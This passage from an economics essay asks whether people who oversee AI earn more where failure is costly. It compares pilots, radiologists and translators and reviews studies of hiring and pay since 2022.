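| Bank tellers | Handling cash | Small | Steady for decades, then down | Stayed low |
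| Taxi drivers | Finding the way | A few deaths | Up | Down |

The severity of failure is a poor predictor of pay. The two best-paid jobs in the table are dangerous, but so are two of the jobs that lost out. Severity also can't explain why pilots' pay fell after 2001 and then recovered, since the consequences of a crash hardly changed. Eight jobs are too few for a statistical test, and they aren't a random sample, but a strong link between severity and pay would have been hard to miss.

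Expertise is a better explanation. It explains about half of the differences in pay between occupations, and why taxi drivers and stock clerks lost out. It doesn't explain why union pilots earned so much more than non-union pilots, or why the pay of people with the same skills rose and fell so much.

Barriers to entry seem necessary for high pay but not sufficient. Bank tellers had almost none, and taxi drivers lost theirs. Non-union pilots had to meet strict licensing requirements and still earned about the same as similar professionals elsewhere. Their pay may be a fair return on their training, but it doesn't include a premium for being responsible for people's lives.

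Bargaining power accounts for much of what is left. Pilots, controllers and mechanics all protect the same airliner, so a crash would cost the same whichever group caused it. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, airline pilots averaged $280,570 in May 2024 and air traffic controllers $142,740. Aircraft mechanics at airlines averaged $99,100 a year later, according to the bureau's *Air Transportation*. Pilots earn more than controllers partly because many pay for their own training, while the government pays to train controllers. We also don't know how many crashes each group prevents, and an airline would reasonably pay more to the group that prevented the most.

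But pilots can also ground an airline by going on strike, while the law forbids controllers to strike. About 13,000 controllers did so anyway in 1981, the year of the task force on cockpit crews, to demand higher pay and safer working rules. Reagan fired those who refused to go back and hired permanent replacements, as Fraher recounts. Few workers are harder to replace than air traffic controllers, but the government still decided it could do without the strikers.

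The harm a failure would cause may therefore affect pay mainly indirectly. Because a crash would be so terrible, the law requires two licensed pilots on an airliner, and that requirement gives their union the power to stop the airline, which it can use in bargaining. People who oversee AI will have similar power only if their employer must use them and can't easily send the work to someone else. Waymo's remote assistants don't meet the second condition, since about half of them already work in the Philippines.

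## Radiologists and translators compared

Radiologists and translators have both worked with AI for years, but radiologists' pay has risen while translators' has fallen. A patient may die if a radiologist misses a tumour, and American rules require a physician to take responsibility for the reading. Most translation errors do little harm, and few translations besides official papers such as birth certificates need a signature. We would expect this contrast if human oversight gained value where failure does serious harm, but the two jobs also differ in who is allowed to do them and in how fast demand has grown.

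### Hinton's forecast and what radiologists earn

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

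He was right that the software would come. By February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 1,041 of them for radiology, according to GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026). But Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active American radiologists grew by about 10% over the decade. In May 2026, 7,469 advertisements for radiologists were open, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. They offered 1,239 in 2026 and filled all but 25, according to AuntMinnie (2026), a news site for medical imaging.

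Sources differ on radiologists' pay. The medical site Medscape put the average for 2025 at $571,000, up 9%, according to Stempniak's *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*. Doximity, a network for doctors, put it at $609,684, according to AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*. Mousa's figure is $520,000, which probably comes from Medscape's previous survey. Medscape later corrected that survey's average to $526,000, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology rises to the No. 3 highest paid specialty, surpassing cardiology*. An older official average, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Radiologist pay, by workplace*, is much lower at $359,820, perhaps because official wage statistics leave out what doctors earn as partners in a practice.

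The 9% rise is a rough figure, because only about 177 radiologists answered Medscape's survey, after about 220 the year before. If individual incomes typically differ from the average by $200,000, the true rise could have been anywhere from 1% to 16%. We can still be fairly confident that pay rose, because Doximity's survey of nearly 23,000 physicians found growth of 6.6% for radiologists and 2% for physicians as a whole.

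Over a longer period, the gain looks smaller. Medscape's average pay for radiologists was about $350,000 in its first report in 2011 and, by Mousa's figures, about the same in 2015. By the 2024 report it was $498,000, roughly equal to the 2011 figure after adjusting for inflation. It has since risen about 15% in two years, while prices rose about 6%. Radiologists were already the second-best-paid specialists in 2011, and they were third in the latest survey, so most of their pay premium over other doctors predates today's AI.

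### Demand for scans and a slow supply of radiologists

Growing demand probably explains much of the recent rise. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiology caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, as the population aged and more Americans had health insurance. The supply of radiologists can't grow quickly because specialist training takes five or six years. RSNA's *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change* also blames stagnant funding for training places.

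The increase in training places has so far produced few extra radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that places rose by 33% between 2010 and 2025, but that the number of practising radiologists rose by only 12% between 2010 and 2022. That raised the number of radiologists per 100,000 people from 11.1 to 11.5. At that rate of growth, each radiologist would have had about 17% more cases in early 2025 than in 2018, or 25% more if the caseload figure already counts cases per radiologist. Pay would probably have risen even without AI.

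Faster reading may itself have raised demand. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the 2000s, a Vancouver hospital that Mousa cites became 27% more productive at X-rays and 98% more productive at CT scans, which combine many X-rays into a detailed picture. Imaging per insured patient in the United States rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. If use of both kinds of scan had grown by 60%, with the same productivity gains as in Vancouver, hours spent on X-rays would have risen by 26%, but hours spent on CT would have fallen by 19% because demand would have grown less than productivity.

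### Narrow tools and the rule that a physician must read

Most radiology software also does too little to replace anyone. Mousa says a typical product looks for one finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest CT. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the products but only a minority of scans. Accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital that didn't supply the training data, and one product mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says detection tools can also slow down radiologists, who have to track down every finding and decide whether it is real.

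Reading scans is also only part of the job. In a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, reading took 36% of their time. If software halved that time, they could take on 22% more cases in the same hours, roughly the growth in caseloads since 2018. But as a commenter on Mousa's article notes, many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read. Software that halved their reading time would nearly double the number of cases each could handle.

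The tools' narrow scope may not protect radiologists for much longer. Aidoc's First Read drafts whole reports, and Here & Now's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) describes new "AI-native" practices that claim to make radiologists more efficient.

As the software improves, oversight becomes a larger part of a radiologist's job, and some employers have begun to measure how well radiologists do it. In Knowable Magazine, Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, says that if a radiologist accepted 99 of every 100 results from software that is right 95% of the time, someone would talk to them. That radiologist must be accepting at least four wrong results in every hundred. An employer who tracked acceptance rates would see which radiologists check carelessly.

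The requirement for a physician could outlast the narrow tools. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The Medicare regulation, in eCFR's *Conditions for payment*, covers radiology services "furnished by a physician" and requires a written report for the patient's record. According to Mousa, if a physician reads the scan and signs the chart, the FDA requires the assisting software only to match products already on sale, but software that works alone needs far stronger evidence. Many malpractice policies also exclude readings that no physician has reviewed.

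Some hospitals would already like to do without the physician. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says AI could replace a great many radiologists now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, which quotes him, replies that the software isn't ready to do this in any meaningful way. Neither side is neutral, since Katz would save money and radiologists would lose work. The rule is probably the reason hospitals like his still pay for the physician.

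The rule explains radiologists' jobs better than their pay. It applied in the early 2010s, when their pay was falling behind inflation, and it applies now that their pay is rising quickly. As with airline pilots, employers need a licensed person because of the rule, but that person's pay depends on how many other licensed people are available.

Gans, who was in the room when Hinton made his forecast, compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. A dead canary might have died of something else, but a live one means the air is safe, so he takes radiologists' success as a reassuring sign for other occupations. But their success is reassuring only for workers in similar conditions. Radiologists have a licence, a payment rule and a slow supply of new colleagues, and most workers have none of these.

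### Breast screening with one reader instead of two

In breast screening, employers are free to remove some of the human checks. Many programmes, including Germany's, have two radiologists read each mammogram, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Early software was a poor substitute for the second radiologist. From 2001 Medicare paid American radiologists $7 extra for each mammogram they read with computer-aided detection, and by 2010 about 74% of mammograms were read with it. Mousa reports that clinics using it did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancers, while other studies showed that a second human reader caught more cancers and slightly reduced callbacks. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018.

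Newer software does much better. The Swedish MASAI trial (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*) randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the usual two readers or reading with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

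The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial was designed to show only that AI led to no more than 20% more of these cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result therefore met the trial's 20% limit but did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and was equally accurate for women without cancer.

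Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method. That means about 112 readings for every 100 women instead of 200, so roughly 88 of the 100 had a single reader. Missing a cancer would be about equally harmful for any of these women, so the harm can't explain which of them got a second reader. That depended on the software's risk score, which is closer to *p*, the chance that something is wrong. Every woman still had at least one human reader, so the trial didn't test what would happen if hospitals removed the last one.

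Few jobs are at stake. A programme that screened a million women a year would need about 880,000 fewer readings, which at 60 readings an hour is the work of about nine full-time radiologists. Since radiologists are scarce, they can move to other scans, and the occupation can keep growing while one of its tasks needs fewer people.

A screening programme can also use AI to supplement human readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the software's score was high enough, the case went to a joint review even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than two readers alone but did not reduce the radiologists' reading.

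Britain is now testing AI as a replacement for the second mammogram reader in a trial that will cover 700,000 women at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). A wider test is useful because MASAI used one AI system in one country. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools studies in which AI worked alone and finds an average score of 0.89 for telling cancers from healthy scans, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But a new programme could expect anything from 0.73 to 0.96, so each one would have to test the software on its own patients. The review concludes that AI is well supported as a second reader, but that the evidence needed to replace the radiologist is still missing.

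### How translators became editors

No payment rule slowed the change for most translators. Software now drafts much of what they used to write, and they correct the draft, which the industry calls post-editing. 樊 (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, cites figures from China's 2026 industry report, which Peng Tianyang, the head of a translation school in Beijing, presented in June. Nearly 30% of translation jobs were done entirely by machine, and about 40% were machine translation that a person then edited. People still have a role in the second group, but most of their work there is oversight.

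The translation industry's output fell in 2025, although the statistics leave out technology companies that sell AI translation. The number of translators, about 6.87 million, was still growing by 0.9% a year, so average earnings outside those companies probably fell. Autor and Thompson's model predicts this combination of slightly more workers and lower pay when machines take over a job's expert tasks.

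Evidence on individual earnings is much thinner for translators than for radiologists. 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), based on interviews with four Chinese translators, reports that rates for written work fell from 350–500 yuan per 1,000 characters (about $50–75) to 150–200 yuan or less. The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because the earlier range was for high-end work and the later one for ordinary work. The pandemic and the retreat of foreign companies from China also reduced demand. Agencies now offer 30–40 yuan for the cheapest jobs.

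In the blog post *AIを使って安く大量に訳す。それが翻訳者の生き残る道なのでしょうか？*, Asano (2026), a Japanese translator, explains why working faster may not help. Asano imagines a translator whose output doubles from 2,500 to 5,000 words a day. She could accept a 30% lower rate and still earn 40% more. But other translators, agencies and clients can use the same software, so competition may push the rate down further. If it falls to half the original rate, she earns the same as before but is responsible for twice as many words.

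A translator who works twice as fast needs twice as many words to fill the same hours. If machines do 30% of the work alone and translators do the rest twice as fast, clients would have to order nearly three times as much translation to keep translators' total hours the same.

Paying by the word also rewards careless checking. Suppose a translator writes 500 characters an hour at 200 yuan per 1,000, earning 100 yuan an hour. If she edits machine drafts at 40 yuan per 1,000, she has to edit 2,500 characters an hour to earn the same. Comparing each sentence with the original might slow her to 1,500 characters an hour, which pays 60 yuan, while skimming 5,000 would pay 200.

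Clients often can't read one of the two languages, so they may not notice which kind of editor they hired. Asano expects clients who see little difference in quality to choose on price and speed. She suggests selling clients something other than words, such as help entering the Japanese market, although she doesn't think charging differently guarantees better pay.

### Whether medical and court work kept its price

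Comparing translators with one another is a better test of whether the cost of failure determines pay than comparing them with radiologists. The same person might translate a shop's slogan and a drug leaflet with the same software, but only a mistake in the leaflet could poison someone. If the cost of failure determined pay, rates for leaflets should have held steady while rates for slogans fell.

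Some of the evidence fits the idea that human work gains value where failure is costly. Anna, one of the four translators in the 虎嗅网 article, concentrated her company on medical work. A day of interpreting (translating speech live) cost 3,500 yuan in 2017, and she can now charge clients who hire her directly up to 8,000 yuan. She thinks AI still can't replace people in live, confidential, high-level meetings. But she is paid to interpret, so her rate isn't evidence that people will earn more by checking machines. Her company also makes 600,000–700,000 yuan a year, still less than the 700,000–800,000 yuan it made before the pandemic.

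Written specialist work seems less protected. Another of the four, Xia Tian, moved into a compliance job at a drug company and now accepts translation work only for at least 250 yuan per 1,000 characters. That is above the ordinary rate but well below the high-end rates of 2017. Two people's prices are too few to settle the question, but they are consistent with specialists keeping a premium over ordinary translators while rates for both fall.

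Interpreters in British public services show that work can be poorly paid even when mistakes can do serious harm. Lingua Media Connect's *What does Translation and Interpreting Studies know about the economic lived realities* (2026), by a doctoral researcher, describes low pay, insecure work and shrinking bargaining power among interpreters whom public services hire through contractors. These interpreters may work in courts and hospitals, where a mistranslated answer could help convict an innocent person or lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. The defendant or patient bears most of that harm, while the contractor gains from paying less. The research is about outsourcing, so it doesn't show that AI lowered anyone's pay.

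A proper test would track translation rates for drug leaflets, contracts, court papers and shop listings from before machine drafts became common, with separate rates for checking and writing. Anna's fees and the British interpreters' pay support different conclusions, and both mostly concern speech, which software took over later than text.

### Why the two occupations diverged

| | Radiologists (United States) | Translators (mainly China) |
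|---|---|---|
| Harm from a mistake | Often severe | Usually small, sometimes severe |
| Who may do the work | Physicians with five or six years of specialist training | Almost anyone, apart from certified work |
| Number per 100,000 people | 11.5 | About 490 |
| Work that machines do alone | Very little | Nearly 30% of jobs |
| Demand | Caseloads up 25% from 2018 to early 2025 | Industry output down in 2025 |
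| Pay | Up about 9% in 2025 | Rates for written work well down |

Radiologists have the advantage in every row, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of costly failure. Demand and limits on entry could each explain much of the difference in pay. Bargaining power differs too, since a hospital may need months to replace a radiologist, while an agency can offer a freelance translator's job to the next person on its list.

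The cases within each occupation are more informative. The Swedish trial suggests that costly failure and a licence protect the last human check better than they protect a second one. Failure is also costly in British interpreters' work, but interpreters are not scarce and they earn little. Anna's skills are somewhat scarce and she may well have gained from that, although nothing in her account suggests that a rule required her clients to hire a person.

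The two occupations are also at different stages of automation. Mousa cites an estimate that only 48% of radiologists used AI in 2024, and most of those still did the reading themselves, whereas many translators already work from a machine's first draft. So radiologists' high pay so far mostly reflects a period in which machines did little of their work. If software that drafts whole reports becomes common, many radiologists' work will be much closer to post-editing. Their pay would then depend more on whether Medicare still requires a physician and how many physicians are willing to do that work.

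## What pay and hiring since 2022 show

Radiologists and translators are two of several hundred occupations. To study the rest, economists have mostly compared jobs where AI can do many of the tasks with jobs where it can do few, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their data cover hiring and pay, but not how much time workers spent checking a machine's work.

Experience is the nearest available measure of oversight skill. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers resolved an AI's hidden errors more than three times as often as beginners did. If employers increasingly need people who can catch such errors, demand for experienced workers should hold up better than demand for beginners, and experienced workers' pay should rise.

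### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The hiring half of this prediction fits the data so far. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, which handles payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do, and divided them into five groups.

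Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed jobs grew by about 10%, much as it did in less exposed jobs.

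This happened without mass layoffs. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, and young people already in those jobs became less likely to leave.

Atkinson and Yamco (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found a similar pattern in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*. Exposure was associated with falling employment only among younger workers, and the effect on overall unemployment was slight. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper in which Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used American résumés and job advertisements and found fewer people entering junior roles. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger call AI a "seniority-biased" technology, meaning that it raises demand for senior workers relative to junior ones.

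The type of AI use seems to matter too. Anthropic publishes data on whether people ask Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. Where asking Claude to do the task was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. Where asking for help was more common, employment of people aged 41 to 49 grew about 2.4 points more. Neither kind of use corresponds to oversight, since someone who hands Claude a whole report and then checks every figure would probably count as automating the task.

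### What else could have caused the gap

Rising interest rates could also explain the gap, because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates only reduced the gap to 17.8 points. The sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how much software firms relied on cheap borrowing. But the gap also barely changed when they left out computer occupations, and it shrank only slightly when they left out technology firms.

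The pandemic hiring cycle is harder to rule out. Exposed jobs gained about 13 points relative to others until mid-2020, had lost that gain by November 2022, and have since lost another 17 points. They fell roughly five points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release, so the timing alone doesn't point to AI. But the decline continued after exposed jobs were back where they started, when a fading boom should have ended.

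Adjusting for education weakens the result most. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and accounting for this cuts the gap from 17.9 points to 9.1. The 95% margin of error on the smaller estimate is about 10 points either way, so the true gap could be zero. The smaller figure is better if something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as the schooling they missed in the pandemic, and the larger is better if AI hurt them by replacing what people learn from books. We can't tell from the data which happened. In another study, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss, Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work weakened the link with AI considerably, but this finding did not replicate in ADP's data.

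The size of the gap also depends on the data source. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, it was 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 in ADP's records. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial firms, but not for education, health and public administration. In those sectors, the Census figures show young people's employment growing about 25 points more in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, while ADP's show it growing 7 points less. Changes in how the Bureau weights its survey seem to account for about half of that 25-point difference.

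This last sector includes hospitals. Because their mistakes can do serious harm, they might have kept hiring people whom banks and software firms no longer wanted. But the sector also includes schools and government offices, where hiring depends on many things besides the harm a mistake could do.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they don't yet know how much of the gap AI caused. They add that their estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis. A reasonable reading is that AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in office work, possibly by half the headline figure or less.

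### Has experience become more valuable?

Hiring has fallen, but pay has changed much less. In ADP's records, base pay followed similar paths in more and less exposed jobs at every age. Among people who stayed with the same employer, it grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Among older new hires, starting pay rose modestly faster in exposed jobs, as we would expect if employers were competing for experience.

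Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs where AI can do much of the work. Employers are also slow to change salaries, so a shortage of experienced people could take some years to affect pay.

In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Dallas Fed economist Scott Davis looked more directly for a premium on experience. He found that average weekly pay in computer systems design rose 16.7% after the autumn of 2022, compared with 7.5% nationwide, while employment in the field fell 5%. Part of the faster pay growth could come from a change in who works in the field. If the lost jobs were all junior ones at half the average pay, losing them would raise the average by 2.6%, which leaves most of the difference unexplained.

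Across 205 occupations, Davis found no relationship between exposure to AI and pay growth since 2022. He then calculated each occupation's experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn beginners. The median premium was 40%. The premium was below 10% for fast-food cooks and above 100% for lawyers, insurance underwriters and marketing specialists.

The link between exposure and pay growth depended on the experience premium. In an occupation with no premium, pay growth was 0.28 percentage points lower for each one-standard-deviation rise in exposure. At the median premium, the difference was close to zero, and in the tenth of occupations with the highest premiums, pay growth was about 0.2 points higher. By my interpolation, exposure goes with faster pay growth once experienced people earn roughly 49% more than beginners, which is true of fewer than half of the occupations.

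The effect is in the direction we would expect if automation made oversight more valuable, but it is tiny. On a $100,000 salary, an extra 0.2 percentage points of pay growth a year adds about $600 to annual pay after three years. Davis also compared occupations that already had different experience premiums, so his results don't show that the premium has grown within any of them. And a high premium doesn't mean that mistakes are dangerous, because marketing specialists have one as large as lawyers'.

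Meanwhile, the US wage premium for a degree fell from about 87% in 2022 to about 78% in 2026 (0.626 to 0.575 on a logarithmic scale), according to a study based on the government's Current Population Survey. Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) quotes the study's abstract. By 2026, workers in fully exposed occupations earned roughly 8% less than they would have in unexposed ones, and this gap explained about 28% of the fall in the premium.

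This conflicts with Davis's finding that exposure made no difference on average. The study of graduates uses individual workers' pay, which makes it easier to compare similar people, whereas an occupation's average pay can rise just because it has fewer beginners. But the study covers graduates of all ages, so experienced graduates may have done better than graduates overall. If AI had made educated judgement scarce across the economy, the pay premium for a degree should have risen.

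### Freelancers whose skills count for less

Changes could show up sooner in online freelancing than in salaried work, because clients hire for one short job at a time and can immediately switch to someone cheaper. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied whether clients on Upwork still chose people for their skill, using data on 49,610 freelancers who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

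The researchers first turned the text of each freelancer's profile into numbers that capture its meaning. For each quarter, they then used people's self-descriptions, education and past jobs, reputation on the platform, and posted hourly rates to predict how many contracts each person would win. To measure the importance of each of these four kinds of information, they ran the prediction with all 16 possible combinations and averaged how much adding that kind changed the result. Finally, they compared how the importance of each kind changed after ChatGPT's release in fields more and less exposed to it.

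In the most exposed fields, the combined importance of the three signals of skill fell by about 7.8% relative to unexposed fields, while the importance of price rose by 1.1%. Over the last four quarters, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%.

The 7.8% is less striking than it sounds because the four contributions have to add up to the predicted number of contracts. Contracts in the most exposed fields fell by 7.0%, so the contributions had to fall by about that much in total. Siddiq and Zhang point this out, and regard the growing importance of price as the real finding.

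Another problem, which they don't emphasise, is that their model covers all fields at once, and a freelancer's title, degree and past contracts all reveal her field. When clients order fewer translations, the word "translator" in a profile predicts fewer contracts. The measured importance of the profile then falls, even if clients still choose among translators as carefully as before.

Two further tests are more convincing because they compare stronger freelancers with weaker ones, and those charging less with those charging more. The advantage of a strong profile shrank more in exposed fields, and work moved towards people with lower rates. By the end of the period, freelancers with lower rates in the most exposed fields were winning 7.9% more contracts, according to UCLA Anderson Review, a magazine of the business school where Siddiq and Zhang work. However, clients may have started posting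 easier jobs and doing the demanding ones themselves with AI. The study also leaves out anyone who closed an account before March 2026, who may well have been hit hardest.

These results are evidence against the idea that skill will earn a premium wherever AI does the routine work. They are weaker evidence about work where failure is costly, because mistakes in most freelance jobs on the platform probably do little harm.

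### More hours at the same rate

A second study of Upwork, *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), covers the work that AI has created. The team, from OpenAI and Upwork, compared AI-related job posts with others. They counted a post as AI-related if it asked for AI skills, required AI tools or involved improving something that AI had produced.

AI-related posts with a fixed price had budgets about 52% higher than others in the same type of work and the same month. Hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher, but people hired by the hour for AI-related work worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. If clients paid the rates they posted, an AI-related hourly contract brought in about 43% more, nearly all of it from the extra hours.

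Clients are buying more hours of this work without paying much more for each one, probably because plenty of freelancers can do it.

The category is too broad to show what checking alone pays. Its largest activity in 2025, at 17.8%, was building chatbots and machine-learning models, and someone who builds a chatbot may do little oversight. The study also comes from two companies that benefit if people believe AI creates work.

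It does contain some evidence about the kind of work clients want. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, testing software for faults had the third-largest gain in its share of all posts, 0.58 percentage points. Corporate and contract law gained 0.49 and immigration law 0.41. Testing is verification, and legal mistakes can be expensive, so these gains are consistent with demand holding up where failure is costly. But the two largest gains went to mobile apps and to video and animation, where most mistakes do little harm, and accounting lost share.

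### Jobs that gain expertise and jobs that lose it

An average over all exposed jobs could hide large gains in some and losses in others. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) divides jobs using Autor and Thompson's idea of expertise. It calls a job "professionalised" if AI takes its easier tasks and "democratised" if AI takes its harder ones. In its sample of over a billion job advertisements, 22% of jobs were professionalised, including radiologist and air traffic controller. Another 52% were democratised, and AI had little effect on the rest.

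PwC, a consultancy that sells advice about AI, reports that salaries in professionalised jobs grew 42% faster than in democratised ones. Advertised pay rose by 37% in the first group and 26% in the second between 2021 and 2025, so pay in the first group rose only about 9% relative to the second. That would still be a meaningful gain if it came from AI. The figures come from job advertisements in six countries, and advertised pay can differ from what people earn.

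Advertisements for professionalised jobs also grew faster, by 39% since 2018 compared with 17%. For earlier automation, Autor and Thompson instead found that employment fell where expertise rose. When pay and vacancies rise together, demand is usually growing, but it could have grown for reasons unrelated to AI, as it did with scans. One of PwC's exceptions, managing childcare services, fits the older pattern better. The work became less expert, and advertisements for it grew by 111% from 2019 while pay rose by only 8%.

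The classification also doesn't sort jobs by how much harm mistakes can do. Recruiters are in the same group as air traffic controllers, while loan officers and finance managers, whose mistakes can lose a lot of money, are in the democratised group. Software developers are also in the democratised group, even though pay in computer systems design has risen quickly.

PwC also reports that American entry-level jobs in exposed occupations grew by 35% between 2019 and 2025 where employers had begun to ask for skills once expected of senior staff, and shrank by 10% where they hadn't. The method may exaggerate this contrast. A skill counts as new in an occupation only if it appears in more than ten entry-level advertisements in 2025, and an occupation with more advertisements reaches that number more easily. Job growth could therefore make an occupation more likely to be classed as one where employers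 ask for new skills.

### Winners and losers in the same occupation

Average pay in an occupation can rise while many of its workers end up worse off. Suppose two clerks spend half their time processing documents and half dealing with customers. Ana's work is worth $30 an hour on documents and $15 with customers, and Ben's is the reverse, so each earns $22.50 an hour. If software takes over the documents, Ben's work is worth $30 an hour and Ana's $15. Ana leaves for a job that pays much less than she used to earn, and average pay in the occupation rises by a third because only Ben remains.

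Freund and Mann built a full model on this idea in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (2025). They grouped about 19,000 tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, into 38 kinds, and had a language model estimate how much time each occupation spends on each kind. They then used the careers of Americans in a long-running survey to estimate how good people are at different tasks. For instance, if someone earns more as an economist than as a software engineer, that is evidence of how well she writes.

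In a simulation where language models took over information-processing tasks, office workers who were best at those tasks left and took large pay cuts. Colleagues who were better with customers or at coordinating stayed and earned more. The largest gains went to people who moved into office work from elsewhere, because their weakness at processing information no longer kept them out.

These projections hold the price of each occupation's output fixed, so newcomers don't push pay down however many arrive. In a real office, they would compete with the workers who stayed. The result still helps explain how oversight could benefit some workers and hurt others with the same job title. A mediocre drafter who is good at spotting errors would gain if drafting disappeared, whereas a fluent writer who hates checking might earn less. Occupational averages combine the two, so a flat average like Davis's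 could hide large changes in individual workers' pay.

### Experts who grade AI

Companies that develop AI models hire doctors, lawyers, engineers and financiers to write difficult test questions and grade the models' answers. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports data on more than 1,000 such professionals from micro1, a platform that recruits them.

Graders earned on average 15–25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was 35–50% for the quarter with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials, and almost zero for those doing the simplest tasks. After controlling for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points larger for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

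The explanation is that once every leading model answers a question correctly, the question no longer shows which model is better. Developers then need new questions near the limit of what the models can do, and few people can write those. Because developers are paying to find out where their models fail, better models make the work harder without making it worthless. The check on a "normal" X-ray, by contrast, loses value as the software's errors become rarer. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the first paper, argues that demand for this sort of evaluation will persist because it makes AI more reliable and extends the range of tasks it can do.

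The pay data may be unreliable because they come from a company that benefits if experts think grading pays well, and the graders themselves reported the pay from their main jobs. Freelance work usually comes without paid holidays, a pension or health insurance. If those benefits add 25% to the value of a salaried hour, a grader who earns 20% more per hour than in a salaried job is slightly worse off.

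A doctor who grades a model's answer about an unusual illness is paid for judgement that few others have. She has no patient, and the worst immediate result of a mistake is a bad test question, so potential harm doesn't explain the premium. The closest thing we have to a market price for checking AI therefore supports the case for expertise and has little to do with the harm a failure would do.

### What the statistics leave out

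None of these studies can show whether overseeing machines pays more where failure is costly. Payroll records and wage surveys classify people by occupation, so a technical writer who now spends all day correcting machine drafts is still counted as a technical writer. If her employer replaced three writers with one higher-paid checker, the statistics would show fewer writers and higher average pay, just as they would if the two lowest-paid writers had left for other reasons.

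Data on the consequences of failure are a little easier to find. O*NET asks workers how serious a mistake would be in their occupation. But each occupation gets a single rating, so translators of drug leaflets and translators of slogans are grouped together. The payroll and wage studies also sort jobs by exposure to AI rather than by this rating.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would cover all workers at short intervals and include their ages and occupations. Such data would show the size of the shortfall in young workers. To study oversight, researchers would also need to know how many hours each person spends checking machine output, what harm a missed error would do, whether the work needs a licence, and what the person earned before the employer adopted AI.

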